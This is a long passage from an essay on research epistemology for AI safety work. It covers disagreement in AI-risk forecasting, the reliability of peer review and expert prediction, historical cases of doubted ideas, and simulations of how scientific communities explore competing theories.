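The two groups also differed in what evidence would most change their minds. For the concerned participants, it tended to be evidence about alignment research, while for the sceptics it was evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A result that reassures one group might therefore not change the other's view. A safety researcher would do well to ask each critic in advance what result would change their mind, rather than assume that her own project will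 produce it.

Most of the gap came from expectations about the longer run. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of extinction or other severe harm over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. So the groups disagreed more about how soon things might go badly than about whether they would.

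The two groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Like Ann and Beth in Elga's example, the two groups disagreed about so many related questions that, by Elga's reasoning, neither had to regard the other as a peer on this one.

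Even participants who did regard each other as peers would have had to decide how to average their estimates, because conciliationism alone does not specify a method. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Averaging on a scale of odds, where going from 0.1% to 1% counts as about as large a step as going from 1% to 10%, gives about 1.7%.

Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among people they trust would signal surprising new evidence. Another possible reason is that people partly follow their group.

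### What has happened since

Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had come to understand the problem better.

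*Expert Opinion* reports that in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. This slightly supports the concerned group's view of AI's speed. It doesn't show that fast progress leads to catastrophe, or that any agenda would prevent one.

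In November 2025 the institute presented a standing panel of experts in *Introducing LEAP*. The experts considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days. They predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest description of events, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported that figure as the chance of rapid progress, but corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference.

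How well people predict the next year of AI progress may not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025 progress slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

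## How well experts predict which research will succeed

Even a well-informed, impartial critic can be a poor judge of which research will succeed. How much a researcher should lower her confidence in a project after a rejection depends partly on how often experts are right about unfinished work. Nobody has tracked this for AI safety agendas, but conferences and funders have tested their own reviewers, and several research teams have asked experts to predict the results of experiments.

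### Two committees for one paper

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

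Those figures make the reviewers look more consistent than they are, because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. Of the papers that the first committee rejected, the other accepted 15%. If acceptance by a second committee meant that a paper was good, these reviewers would reject 51% of good papers and 85% of the others. With those rates instead of the invented ones used earlier, one rejection would lower the researcher's credence from 0.30 to 0.20 rather than to 0.18.

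Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. To test accuracy, they checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation.

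The committees also had trouble agreeing on the best papers. In 2021, one recommended 29 papers for talks or special notice and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper before they settle their scores, but this barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

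Authors were no better than reviewers at judging their own papers. In 2021, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time. A researcher who dismisses reviewers as unreliable still needs a reason to trust her own opinion of her work more than theirs.

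Two newer analyses cover ICLR, another large machine learning conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the ratings reviewers gave before any discussion. It estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 at the 2023 conference to 0.19 at the 2027 one. The number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458 over the same period. In its simulations, the chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%. Fewer papers stood out, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. Careless reviewing does not seem to explain these changes, at least up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Most of the decline in the final year came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

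Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found no robust trend at the same conference between 2017 and 2025, and estimated that two committees would disagree about 20–25% of papers. The two results are compatible because Huang used final scores, which reviewers could revise after reading one another's comments and the authors' replies, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no clear trend in final scores. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated real reviewers' revisions without adding new information about the papers, the simulated reviewers agreed more but selected worse papers. So if the researcher's three critics have talked one another into a shared verdict, she may learn less from their agreement than she would have from their first impressions.

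### Judging work that nobody has done yet

Reviewing grant applications is closer to judging a research agenda, since reviewers read a plan rather than a finished paper. Researchers often measure reviewers' reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite figures for single reviewers of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At those levels, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement among reviewers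 of the same application.

Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with averages of 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, the opposite of what the team had expected. Reviewers' habits, such as being consistently harsh or generous, explained only about 3% of the disagreement. So a researcher can seldom blame a bad review on a harsh reviewer, and a second specialist may well disagree with the first.

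Two analyses of NIH grants, both described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, seem to conflict about whether peer review scores predict a grant's success. The first covered about 130,000 grants and found that those scoring one standard deviation worse led to about 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer highly influential papers. The pattern held among applicants with similar careers and publication records, so the panels were not simply rewarding reputation. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, then reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles. Within that group, the scores did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. Given one of each, the productive grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with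 50% by chance.

Both findings can be true. With so many grants, a small average difference shows up clearly in the statistics but hardly helps anyone choose between two applications. The two analyses may mean that panels can recognise the best 2% and the weak applications, but cannot rank the good ones in between, where most funders have to set their cutoff.

None of these studies tests whether the panels were right to reject applications, because unfunded applications usually produce no results to count. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) also point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that funders do not choose randomly which few lower-scoring applications to support, and that they negotiate with applicants to fix faults the reviewers found. A reviewer who correctly spots a serious flaw may therefore prompt the applicant to fix it, and the warning then looks mistaken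 when the project succeeds.

Reviewers seem to agree more about weak work than about strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, whatever their level of expertise. Some of this gap is due to chance, since reviewers who reject most applications will often happen to reject the same ones, but the gap also fits the results from NeurIPS. A researcher has more reason to worry when a colleague points to a definite fault in her method, particularly if a second colleague finds it independently, than when a colleague merely thinks other agendas are more exciting.

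### How reviewers treat new ideas

Sceptics might be reliable about ordinary projects but not unusual ones. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied this by randomly assigning evaluators to research proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

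Reviewers who give novel projects low scores are not necessarily mistaken, because such projects may fail more often. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes an analysis of 773,311 papers from 2001, which classed 11% of them as novel because they combined existing knowledge in unprecedented ways. Researchers often cited these papers little for years and more later, which makes early citation counts a poor test of whether reviewers were right. Reviewers could mark down an AI safety agenda that draws on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and an evaluation that comes too soon could then underrate it.

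### Predicting which AI idea works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the researcher's situation, because it measures success by how well a method works rather than by citations. Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited five researchers with relevant experience for each of five topics, including alignment, and these researchers judged 45 pairs in all. The majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about as often as a coin toss. Using only the best researcher in each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those researchers only after seeing the answers.

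This result is easy to overstate, because Wen and colleagues chose the pairs to be challenging and the experts spent an average of nine minutes on each. With only 45 pairs, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if each group of five had tossed coins.

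An AI system trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons did better on the same pairs, getting 64.4% right. It got 77% right on a larger set of 1,585 pairs. Leading models without that training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a follow-up with 11,488 pairs, reports that a small model reached 77.1% after training, while the much larger GPT-5 reached 61.1% without it.

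Current models need less help when the experiments are small and the models are given the details. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models the code for a machine learning task and a proposed change to it. The best model correctly predicted whether the change would improve the score 82% of the time. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in effect size, and like the other four models, it underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues did not test people on the same changes.

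### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in expert judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions in seconds. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs the expert can observe are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions aren't met.

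The experiments on pairs of AI ideas suggest that AI research meets the first condition better than the second. If a model trained on past outcomes can predict new ones, the descriptions of the ideas must contain some signs of which will succeed. But few people check thousands of their own predictions against results. A researcher learns in detail how her own projects turned out, hears about other people's mainly when they work, and seldom writes down what she expected.

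Experts can at least sometimes tell when they can't predict a result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts got about 20% right, in the same range as the AI models. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable, whereas the models' ratings were nearly useless. So a researcher should ask a critic how predictable he thinks the outcome is, as well as what he predicts. If he doubts that her agenda will matter but says nobody could know, his doubt is very little evidence.

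AI safety meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for some judgements and not for others. Suppose an experienced colleague says that a researcher's detector will fail once she changes the training data. He has probably seen many detectors fail, and she can find out within days whether he is right. This is a dispute about progress, and his intuition deserves respect. If he instead says that the detector will not matter for systems far more capable than people, he has never seen how such a case turns out. The patterns he has learned may also change, since each generation of models can behave differently from the last. He may still have an excellent argument, but she should assess the argument itself, because his intuition adds little and her own feeling that the work will matter is no better trained.

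Tests of research skill show the same gap. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design a series of experiments on fixed machine learning problems, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model matched the strongest expert's results with less than half the computing time. But every problem came with a fast and accurate score, and nobody had to decide whether the problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two of the models on four of the problems, those models' efficiency fell by roughly half. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but it suggests that skill at improving a visible score only partly carries over to work where researchers must build their own measure of success, as in AI safety.

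### Doubted ideas that succeeded

When nobody has a trustworthy record of predictions, people often argue from history. Those who persist can point to continental drift, which many North American geologists ridiculed before it returned as part of plate tectonics. Alfred Wegener had suggested that forces connected with the Earth's rotation and the tides might move the continents. The sceptics' main objection was that these forces were far too weak, as physicists had correctly calculated, but they were wrong to infer that the continents had not moved. Most minds changed in the 1960s because of new evidence, especially the magnetic patterns in the rock of the ocean floor, which was unavailable to critics in the 1920s.

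The bacterial theory of ulcers is the favourite example of a mistaken rejection. Both it and the rival acid theory date from the end of the nineteenth century, Šešelja notes. After a 1954 study seemed to refute the bacterial theory, doctors ridiculed attempts to apply it, including those of the Greek doctor John Lykoudis. When an Australian conference rejected Marshall and Warren's abstract in 1983, Marshall concluded that the reviewers must have placed it in the bottom 10%. The conference accepted 56 of 67 abstracts, so the bottom sixth is closer. Reviewers are supposed to be at their best when they screen out the weakest work, which was nearly all these reviewers had to do, and they still rejected this abstract by mistake.

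Marshall and Warren had a great advantage over an AI safety researcher because other laboratories could look for the bacterium in patients' stomachs, and doctors could give antibiotics and see whether the ulcers came back. By 1994 an NIH panel was recommending antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, those with a single trainable layer, could not learn some basic patterns, and interest in the field declined. A practical method for training networks with several layers became popular in 1986. In the 1990s these networks could read handwritten digits on cheques, but by the early 2000s many machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked as well. A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks.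 In 2012 a network from Hinton's laboratory won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up.

The sceptics judged the evidence available at the time fairly well. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1995, and they succeeded in 2012 only after both had become available. A researcher who cites this case as a reason to persist should therefore say what she expects to change. For example, she might predict that her techniques will start to matter when models reach a certain size, which her critics can then examine. It isn't enough to expect that time will prove her right, because researchers whose methods never recovered expected that too.

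### Doubted ideas that failed

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was that the apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should also have released a dangerous amount of radiation. Within months several major laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the effect, and in November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of it. Some researchers have kept working on cold fusion since then, but they have not produced an experiment that others can reliably repeat.

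Polywater was an apparently new form of water that Soviet chemists collected in very thin glass and quartz tubes in the 1960s. It was thicker than ordinary water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. Laboratories in several countries studied it, publishing hundreds of papers. Sceptics suspected that the samples were contaminated. The chemist Denis Rousseau showed that human sweat had an infrared spectrum very similar to polywater's, and in 1973 Boris Derjaguin, the leading proponent, accepted that impurities explained the results.

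Nobody could have told these cases from the successes by the scientists' reputations. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist and Derjaguin an eminent physical chemist, while Marshall was a young doctor still in training. A better sign was that the effects weakened as the experiments improved. Cleaner tubes yielded less polywater, and more careful measurements found less unexplained heat, whereas the ulcer bacterium kept turning up as more people looked for it. The researcher can apply this test to her own results by checking whether her detection rate holds up when another group plants the goals without telling her what they are. If it doesn't, she has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. If the rate holds up, her methods are real, though they could still be irrelevant.

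### Why famous successes cannot give the odds

Of five ideas that experts doubted, three succeeded (continental drift, the bacterial theory of ulcers and neural networks) and two failed (cold fusion and polywater). That success rate reflects only who chose the examples. People write books about doubted ideas that changed a science, but rarely about ideas that a few people pursued for ten years and then dropped.

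Suppose researchers have persisted with 1,000 ideas that their informed peers doubted, and that 80% of the successes become famous but only 2% of the failures do. These numbers are invented. The table shows what a reader of history would see at three different success rates.

| True success rate | Famous successes | Famous failures | Success rate among famous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
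| 5% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 20% | 160 | 16 | 91% |

Two-thirds of famous outcasts could have been right even if 95% of all those who persisted were wrong, because successes are more likely to become famous. Famous cases can therefore make persistence look more successful than it is. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely successes and failures were to become famous, and nobody has those figures. The cases do prove that informed sceptics can be wrong for decades, but they don't show how often this happens.

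A selection effect also makes sceptics look more accurate than they are. If Marshall and Warren had given up in 1983 and nobody had taken their place, the rejection of their abstract would have looked like sound judgement. When a good idea is abandoned because reviewers wrongly doubted it, no evidence of their mistake remains, so the number of doubted ideas that later succeeded is only a lower limit on the number they wrongly doubted.

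To estimate properly how often doubted research directions succeed, someone would have to list directions when reviewers first doubted them and record how likely each reviewer thought success was. They would then have to follow every direction for a fixed period, including abandoned ones, and have judges who had not seen the original reviews decide which had succeeded. Since the more promising of the doubted ideas probably attract more persistent people, it would also help if a funder chose some rejected proposals by lottery and funded them.

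*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes a small experiment that compared reviewers' ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and a language model wrote the rest. After the first ratings, the experimenters assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who carried them out regardless of rating, so nobody could improve the record by dropping unpromising ideas early. When reviewers scored the results, ratings of the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ones, enough to erase the AI ideas' initial lead.

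AI safety researchers would struggle to collect enough cases to measure how often doubted agendas succeed. If they followed 20 such agendas to the end, the chance of seeing no successes would be 36% if each agenda had a 5% chance of succeeding, and 12% if each had a 10% chance. Even knowing that all 20 had failed would therefore leave the success rate very uncertain. Few reviewers have put their doubts in writing in advance, as Open Philanthropy's did for MIRI's mathematical work, and for most agendas nobody can yet say what counts as success. Funders could begin with smaller predictions by asking each reviewer for the probability that a project will reach a stated result within a year. After a few hundred answers, they would know whose doubts about progress to take seriously.

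## Whether a field gains when its members hold to different views

Nobody yet knows which reviewers' doubts to trust, so a field takes a risk if all its members act on the same ones. Some philosophers therefore defend stubborn scientists because their persistence benefits the rest of the field, even if they are usually wrong. Kitcher argued for dividing a field's work among different approaches, but he assumed that everyone knows each approach's chance of success. Philosophers have since written computer simulations in which scientists must learn those chances from their own results and one another's.

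### Theories as slot machines

Many of these simulations use a *bandit model*, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Each machine stands for a theory or method and pays out at a fixed but unknown rate. Suppose machine A wins 50.1% of the time and machine B 50.0%. A group of scientists tries to find the better machine by repeating four steps.

1. Each scientist chooses the machine she currently thinks is better.
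2. She plays it 1,000 times and counts her wins.
3. She shares the count with her colleagues.
4. Everyone revises her estimates of both machines, using all the results she has seen.

A scientist's estimate is roughly the number of wins she knows about divided by the number of plays. Someone who has seen 10 wins in 20 plays and someone who has seen 10,000 in 20,000 both estimate 0.5, but new results will change the first person's estimate much more. A run succeeds if everyone has settled on the better machine after many rounds. The experimenters then start again with new opinions and new random results, and the group's score is the share of runs that succeed.

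The two machines are hard to tell apart. If someone played each one 1,000 times, the worse machine would come out ahead about 47% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 1.35 million plays of each machine.

Suppose ten scientists with weak initial opinions start evenly divided and share all their results. The five who play A are unlucky and win only 2,460 of their 5,000 plays, or 49.2%. Luck at least this bad happens about one time in ten. The five who play B win exactly half. All ten now rate B more highly, so in the next round they all play B. They learn B's rate very precisely, but their estimate of A stays at 49.2% because nobody plays A any more.

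People who underestimate a slot machine can stay wrong about it because they stop playing and don't collect the results that would correct them. If they had overestimated it, they would have kept playing and discovered their mistake. An AI safety agenda could be underestimated in the same way if its first few experiments went badly and everyone who might have tried again moved to something else.

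### Temporary diversity

In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that groups of simulated scientists could do better by communicating less. He compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only her own results and those of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a ring, misleading results reach only a few scientists, so somebody is more likely to keep testing the better theory until the results show that it is better.

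Zollman found that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, because early results then change fewer minds. But groups did badly if their members had strong opinions and also saw few results, since many never accepted the better theory. He concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, in which its members pursue different theories for a while and then agree. One of his examples was the bacterial theory of ulcers, which most researchers dropped too soon.

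The benefit of communicating less depends heavily on the size of the group and how much better one theory is than the other. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better theory succeeded 51% of the time rather than 50.1%, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, fully connected groups found the better theory in 99.12% of runs and rings in 100%, but the connected groups took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the rings took 1,977.

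Less communication therefore helps only when the theories are hard to tell apart, the group is small and data are scarce. That sounds like AI safety, where many agendas have few researchers and decisive experiments are rare. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are too simple for anyone to know which real communities they represent. They find it odd to recommend that scientists share less data when data are hardest to get. They would rather let everyone see every result and have some scientists who are stubborn or like to explore, or a higher standard of evidence for dropping a theory.

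They have more confidence in the value of temporary diversity itself, which appeared in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, by Smaldino and colleagues (2024), likewise argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging it. These range from individual inertia to sparse social networks. The same mechanisms can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works, as Wu and O'Connor point out in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*

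### Speed and accuracy

Zollman's scientists exchange results but not opinions. In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven simulated scientists who also respond to one another's opinions, as conciliationism requires. *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics* (Douven and Kelp, 2011) describes the model and its results. Each scientist estimates a quantity between 0 and 1, and in every round she receives a measurement with some random error. A steadfast scientist moves to the midpoint between her old estimate and the measurement. A conciliatory scientist first averages her estimate with every other estimate within 0.1 of it. She then gives this average 90% of the weight and the new measurement 10%.

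Steadfast scientists got fairly close to the truth quickly but then stopped improving, while conciliatory ones took longer and ended up closer. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a scientist's estimate starts 0.5 away from the truth, and ignore measurement errors at first. If she is steadfast, the distance halves every round and is about 0.06 after three rounds. If she is conciliatory and her colleagues start near her, it shrinks by only a tenth each round and takes 16 rounds to fall below 0.1. But if each measurement can be off by up to 0.2, the steadfast scientist's estimate will keep fluctuating, typically about 0.07 from the truth, while estimates in a conciliatory group of 25 will typically end up about 0.01 away.

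Douven concluded that how peers should respond to disagreement depends on whether they need speed or accuracy. Justin and colleagues object that his conciliatory and steadfast scientists differ in more than their response to peers, since the conciliatory ones also give each new measurement only a fifth as much weight. When both groups gave it half the weight, the trade-off disappeared, and the conciliatory scientists were at least as accurate as the steadfast ones. This objection is convincing, and it suggests that Douven's result was mostly about how much weight to put on the latest measurement.

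The objection doesn't affect another of Douven and Kelp's conclusions, that a scientist who discovers a disagreement must recheck her own evidence and examine her opponent's argument with an open mind. They think splitting the difference, by contrast, is only sometimes a good idea.

### Changing one's mind and changing one's work

Justin and colleagues built a bandit model that separates what scientists believe from what they work on. The model's two machines had success rates of 0.501 and 0.500, and the scientists worked in groups of 3 to 12 in which everyone communicated with everyone else. Each scientist made 1,000 plays a round for 10,000 rounds, and the team ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

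In every round, the scientists updated on the shared results and then told one another their estimates. Steadfast scientists ignored their colleagues' estimates, while conciliatory ones adopted the group's average. The team also tried a milder form of conciliation, in which a scientist kept her estimate but became less sure of it the more her colleagues disagreed with her, as if she had seen fewer plays.

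When scientists always played their favourite machine, both kinds of conciliation made the group clearly less likely to find the better one. Scientists who average their estimates all have the same favourite, so a misleading batch of results can make them all abandon the better machine at the same time. Milder conciliation has a similar effect because it leaves scientists unsure, so they react strongly to the same new results and soon agree. Steadfast scientists see those results too, but their different starting opinions keep some of them playing each machine for longer.

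The disadvantage disappeared when each scientist tried the other machine 0.5% of the time. In a group of ten, somebody then plays the neglected machine about once every 20 rounds, or about 500,000 times over a whole run, which is enough to correct many early mistakes. Groups of most sizes still failed in some runs, so the problem had not simply become easy.

The team also simulated scientists who switched machines only after the other one had looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of 10 rounds, both conciliatory and steadfast groups did better than when their members always played the machine they currently favoured, but steadfast groups kept an advantage. With a wait of 50 rounds, conciliatory groups of ten converged on the better machine in 93.1% of runs and steadfast groups in 95.7%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and it shrank further with longer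 waits.

In this model, conciliation does the most harm when scientists let their opinions dictate their work. Under the first position, the AI safety researcher should do that, changing her work along with her credence. Under the third, she can concede that her critics may well be right and still continue, which resembles waiting 50 rounds before switching. If she is going to continue anyway, the simulations give her no reason to remain confident. They also don't show that conciliation helps the group, so the case for it still depends on whether it makes her own beliefs more accurate.

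Šešelja, who co-wrote the study, had already argued in *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* (2019) that earlier simulations did not support staying steadfast in one's beliefs. In a later lecture, Šešelja (2025) points out that the new results also complicate the advice that Fleisher's social reasons would suggest, which is to prefer research that adds variety or provokes disagreement. If scientists already explore enough, further differences of opinion may add nothing.

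### What is good for one scientist and for a group

Scientists who always test their favourite option do well as a group, even if it is unreasonable for each of them to ignore her peers. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks examine such cases mathematically in *The Independence Thesis*. The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. If it is true, good advice for a lone scientist may be bad advice for a community, and vice versa. Mayo-Wilson and his colleagues count a method as good if the chance of choosing the best option approaches certainty as research continues forever.

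One of their examples is a method that works for a lone scientist but can fail in a group. In round n, a scientist working alone tries a theory at random with probability 1/n, and otherwise works on the theory that has done best so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps returning to every theory and eventually finds the best. Under the same method, she explores less when she can also see other people's results, and with one colleague the probability drops to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so if both scientists follow the method, each will make fewer than two random trials on average, however long they work, and they may settle on the wrong theory.

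Another method of choosing which theory to work on fails for a lone scientist but works in a group. Each scientist has a favourite theory, which she tries with probability 1/n in round n. Otherwise she works on whichever theory has done best so far. If she is alone and her favourite does well at first, she may never try anything else. But if every theory is someone's favourite and results spread through the community, each theory gets tested enough that everyone ends up working on the best one. The scientists are only mildly stubborn, since by round 100 each has a 1% chance of trying her favourite unless it has done better than the others.

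Part of the thesis fails under a stricter standard, which requires a method to work whatever other scientists in the network are doing. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that if every member of a group uses a method that meets this standard, the group meets it too. But a group can meet it even when none of its members would alone.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They argue that a common example, the information cascade, in which people follow the choices of those who went before them, can be understood as cooperation. The same may be true of the advocates, since a scientist who knows that colleagues are testing the other theories can reasonably test her own favourite. But AI safety researchers can't use the theorem to defend every kind of stubbornness, because it assumes that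 each theory has an advocate and that the advocates follow the evidence most of the time.

### What the models leave out

In these bandit models, every play of a slot machine is plainly a win or a loss, and the scientists never disagree about what to measure. AI safety researchers get similarly clear results about their progress, but not about whether their work is relevant. Suppose agenda A finds 95% of the goals hidden in test models and agenda B finds 70%, but only B's methods would work on far more capable systems. Researchers who judged agendas by detection rates would all choose A, and further exploration would only make them more certain of that choice. The field would need people who disagreed about what to measure.

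In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated groups of ten scientists who collected evidence for 100 rounds about whether a hypothesis was true. Some members consistently overrated the evidence's support for the hypothesis, and others underrated it. When the evidence was weak, groups that shared raw results did worse than groups that didn't communicate, because sharing gave members more evidence to misread. Groups that averaged their beliefs did best, since individual errors tended to cancel out. The errors would not cancel out if everyone made the same one because of a shared assumption.

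Groups that exchanged only yes-or-no verdicts did worst. Members treated each verdict as new evidence, so a few early mistakes could make the whole group certain of something false. AI safety researchers do something similar when they tell one another only that an agenda is "promising" or "hopeless". They would do better to give a probability and the results behind it. Assaad cautions that such models show only what could happen and often conflict because they represent communication differently.

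In bandit models, a theory's chance of success also never changes, which Mayo-Wilson and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Research on neural networks, for example, produced far better results for the same effort in 2012 than in 1995. When success rates can change, an old failure is weaker evidence against an agenda, and researchers have more reason to try it again.

The simulated scientists also have a lot of time. If a round represents a month of work, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. A field with only a few years to decide therefore cannot rely on exploration to correct its early mistakes.

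Exploration is easy in the simulations, because every play takes the same resources and scientists can switch machines without retraining. Justin and colleagues note that it may be far too expensive in experimental physics because of the equipment, and unethical in medicine if doctors had to keep using a drug they think is much worse. In AI safety, a mathematician may need little more than a salary, while someone who tests methods on the largest models needs a lot of computing power and often the developer's permission.

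Real researchers also cannot explore in such small amounts. If ten people each gave 0.5% of their time to a neglected agenda, together they would spend less than three weeks a year on it. That is hardly enough to learn an unfamiliar field, let alone test its ideas. Somebody would probably have to work on the agenda full time for a year or more.

Finally, each simulated scientist chooses her own machine, whereas a few donors pay for much of the research in AI safety. Researchers with different views may still all work on the same agenda if they depend on a funder that supports only its favourite. They would be as vulnerable to an early mistake as the conciliatory scientists who always play their favourite machine, even though none of them had changed her mind. Their disagreement would do little for the field unless the funder also paid for work it doubted.

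## MIRI's agent foundations research and its reviewers

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although it did not expect the research to help much. Twelve experts had already examined MIRI's mathematical work and found most of it unimpressive. The episode is unusually well documented for a dispute over a safety agenda, because Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and MIRI published its replies, along with its own forecasts of what the experts would say.

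### Why MIRI wanted new foundations

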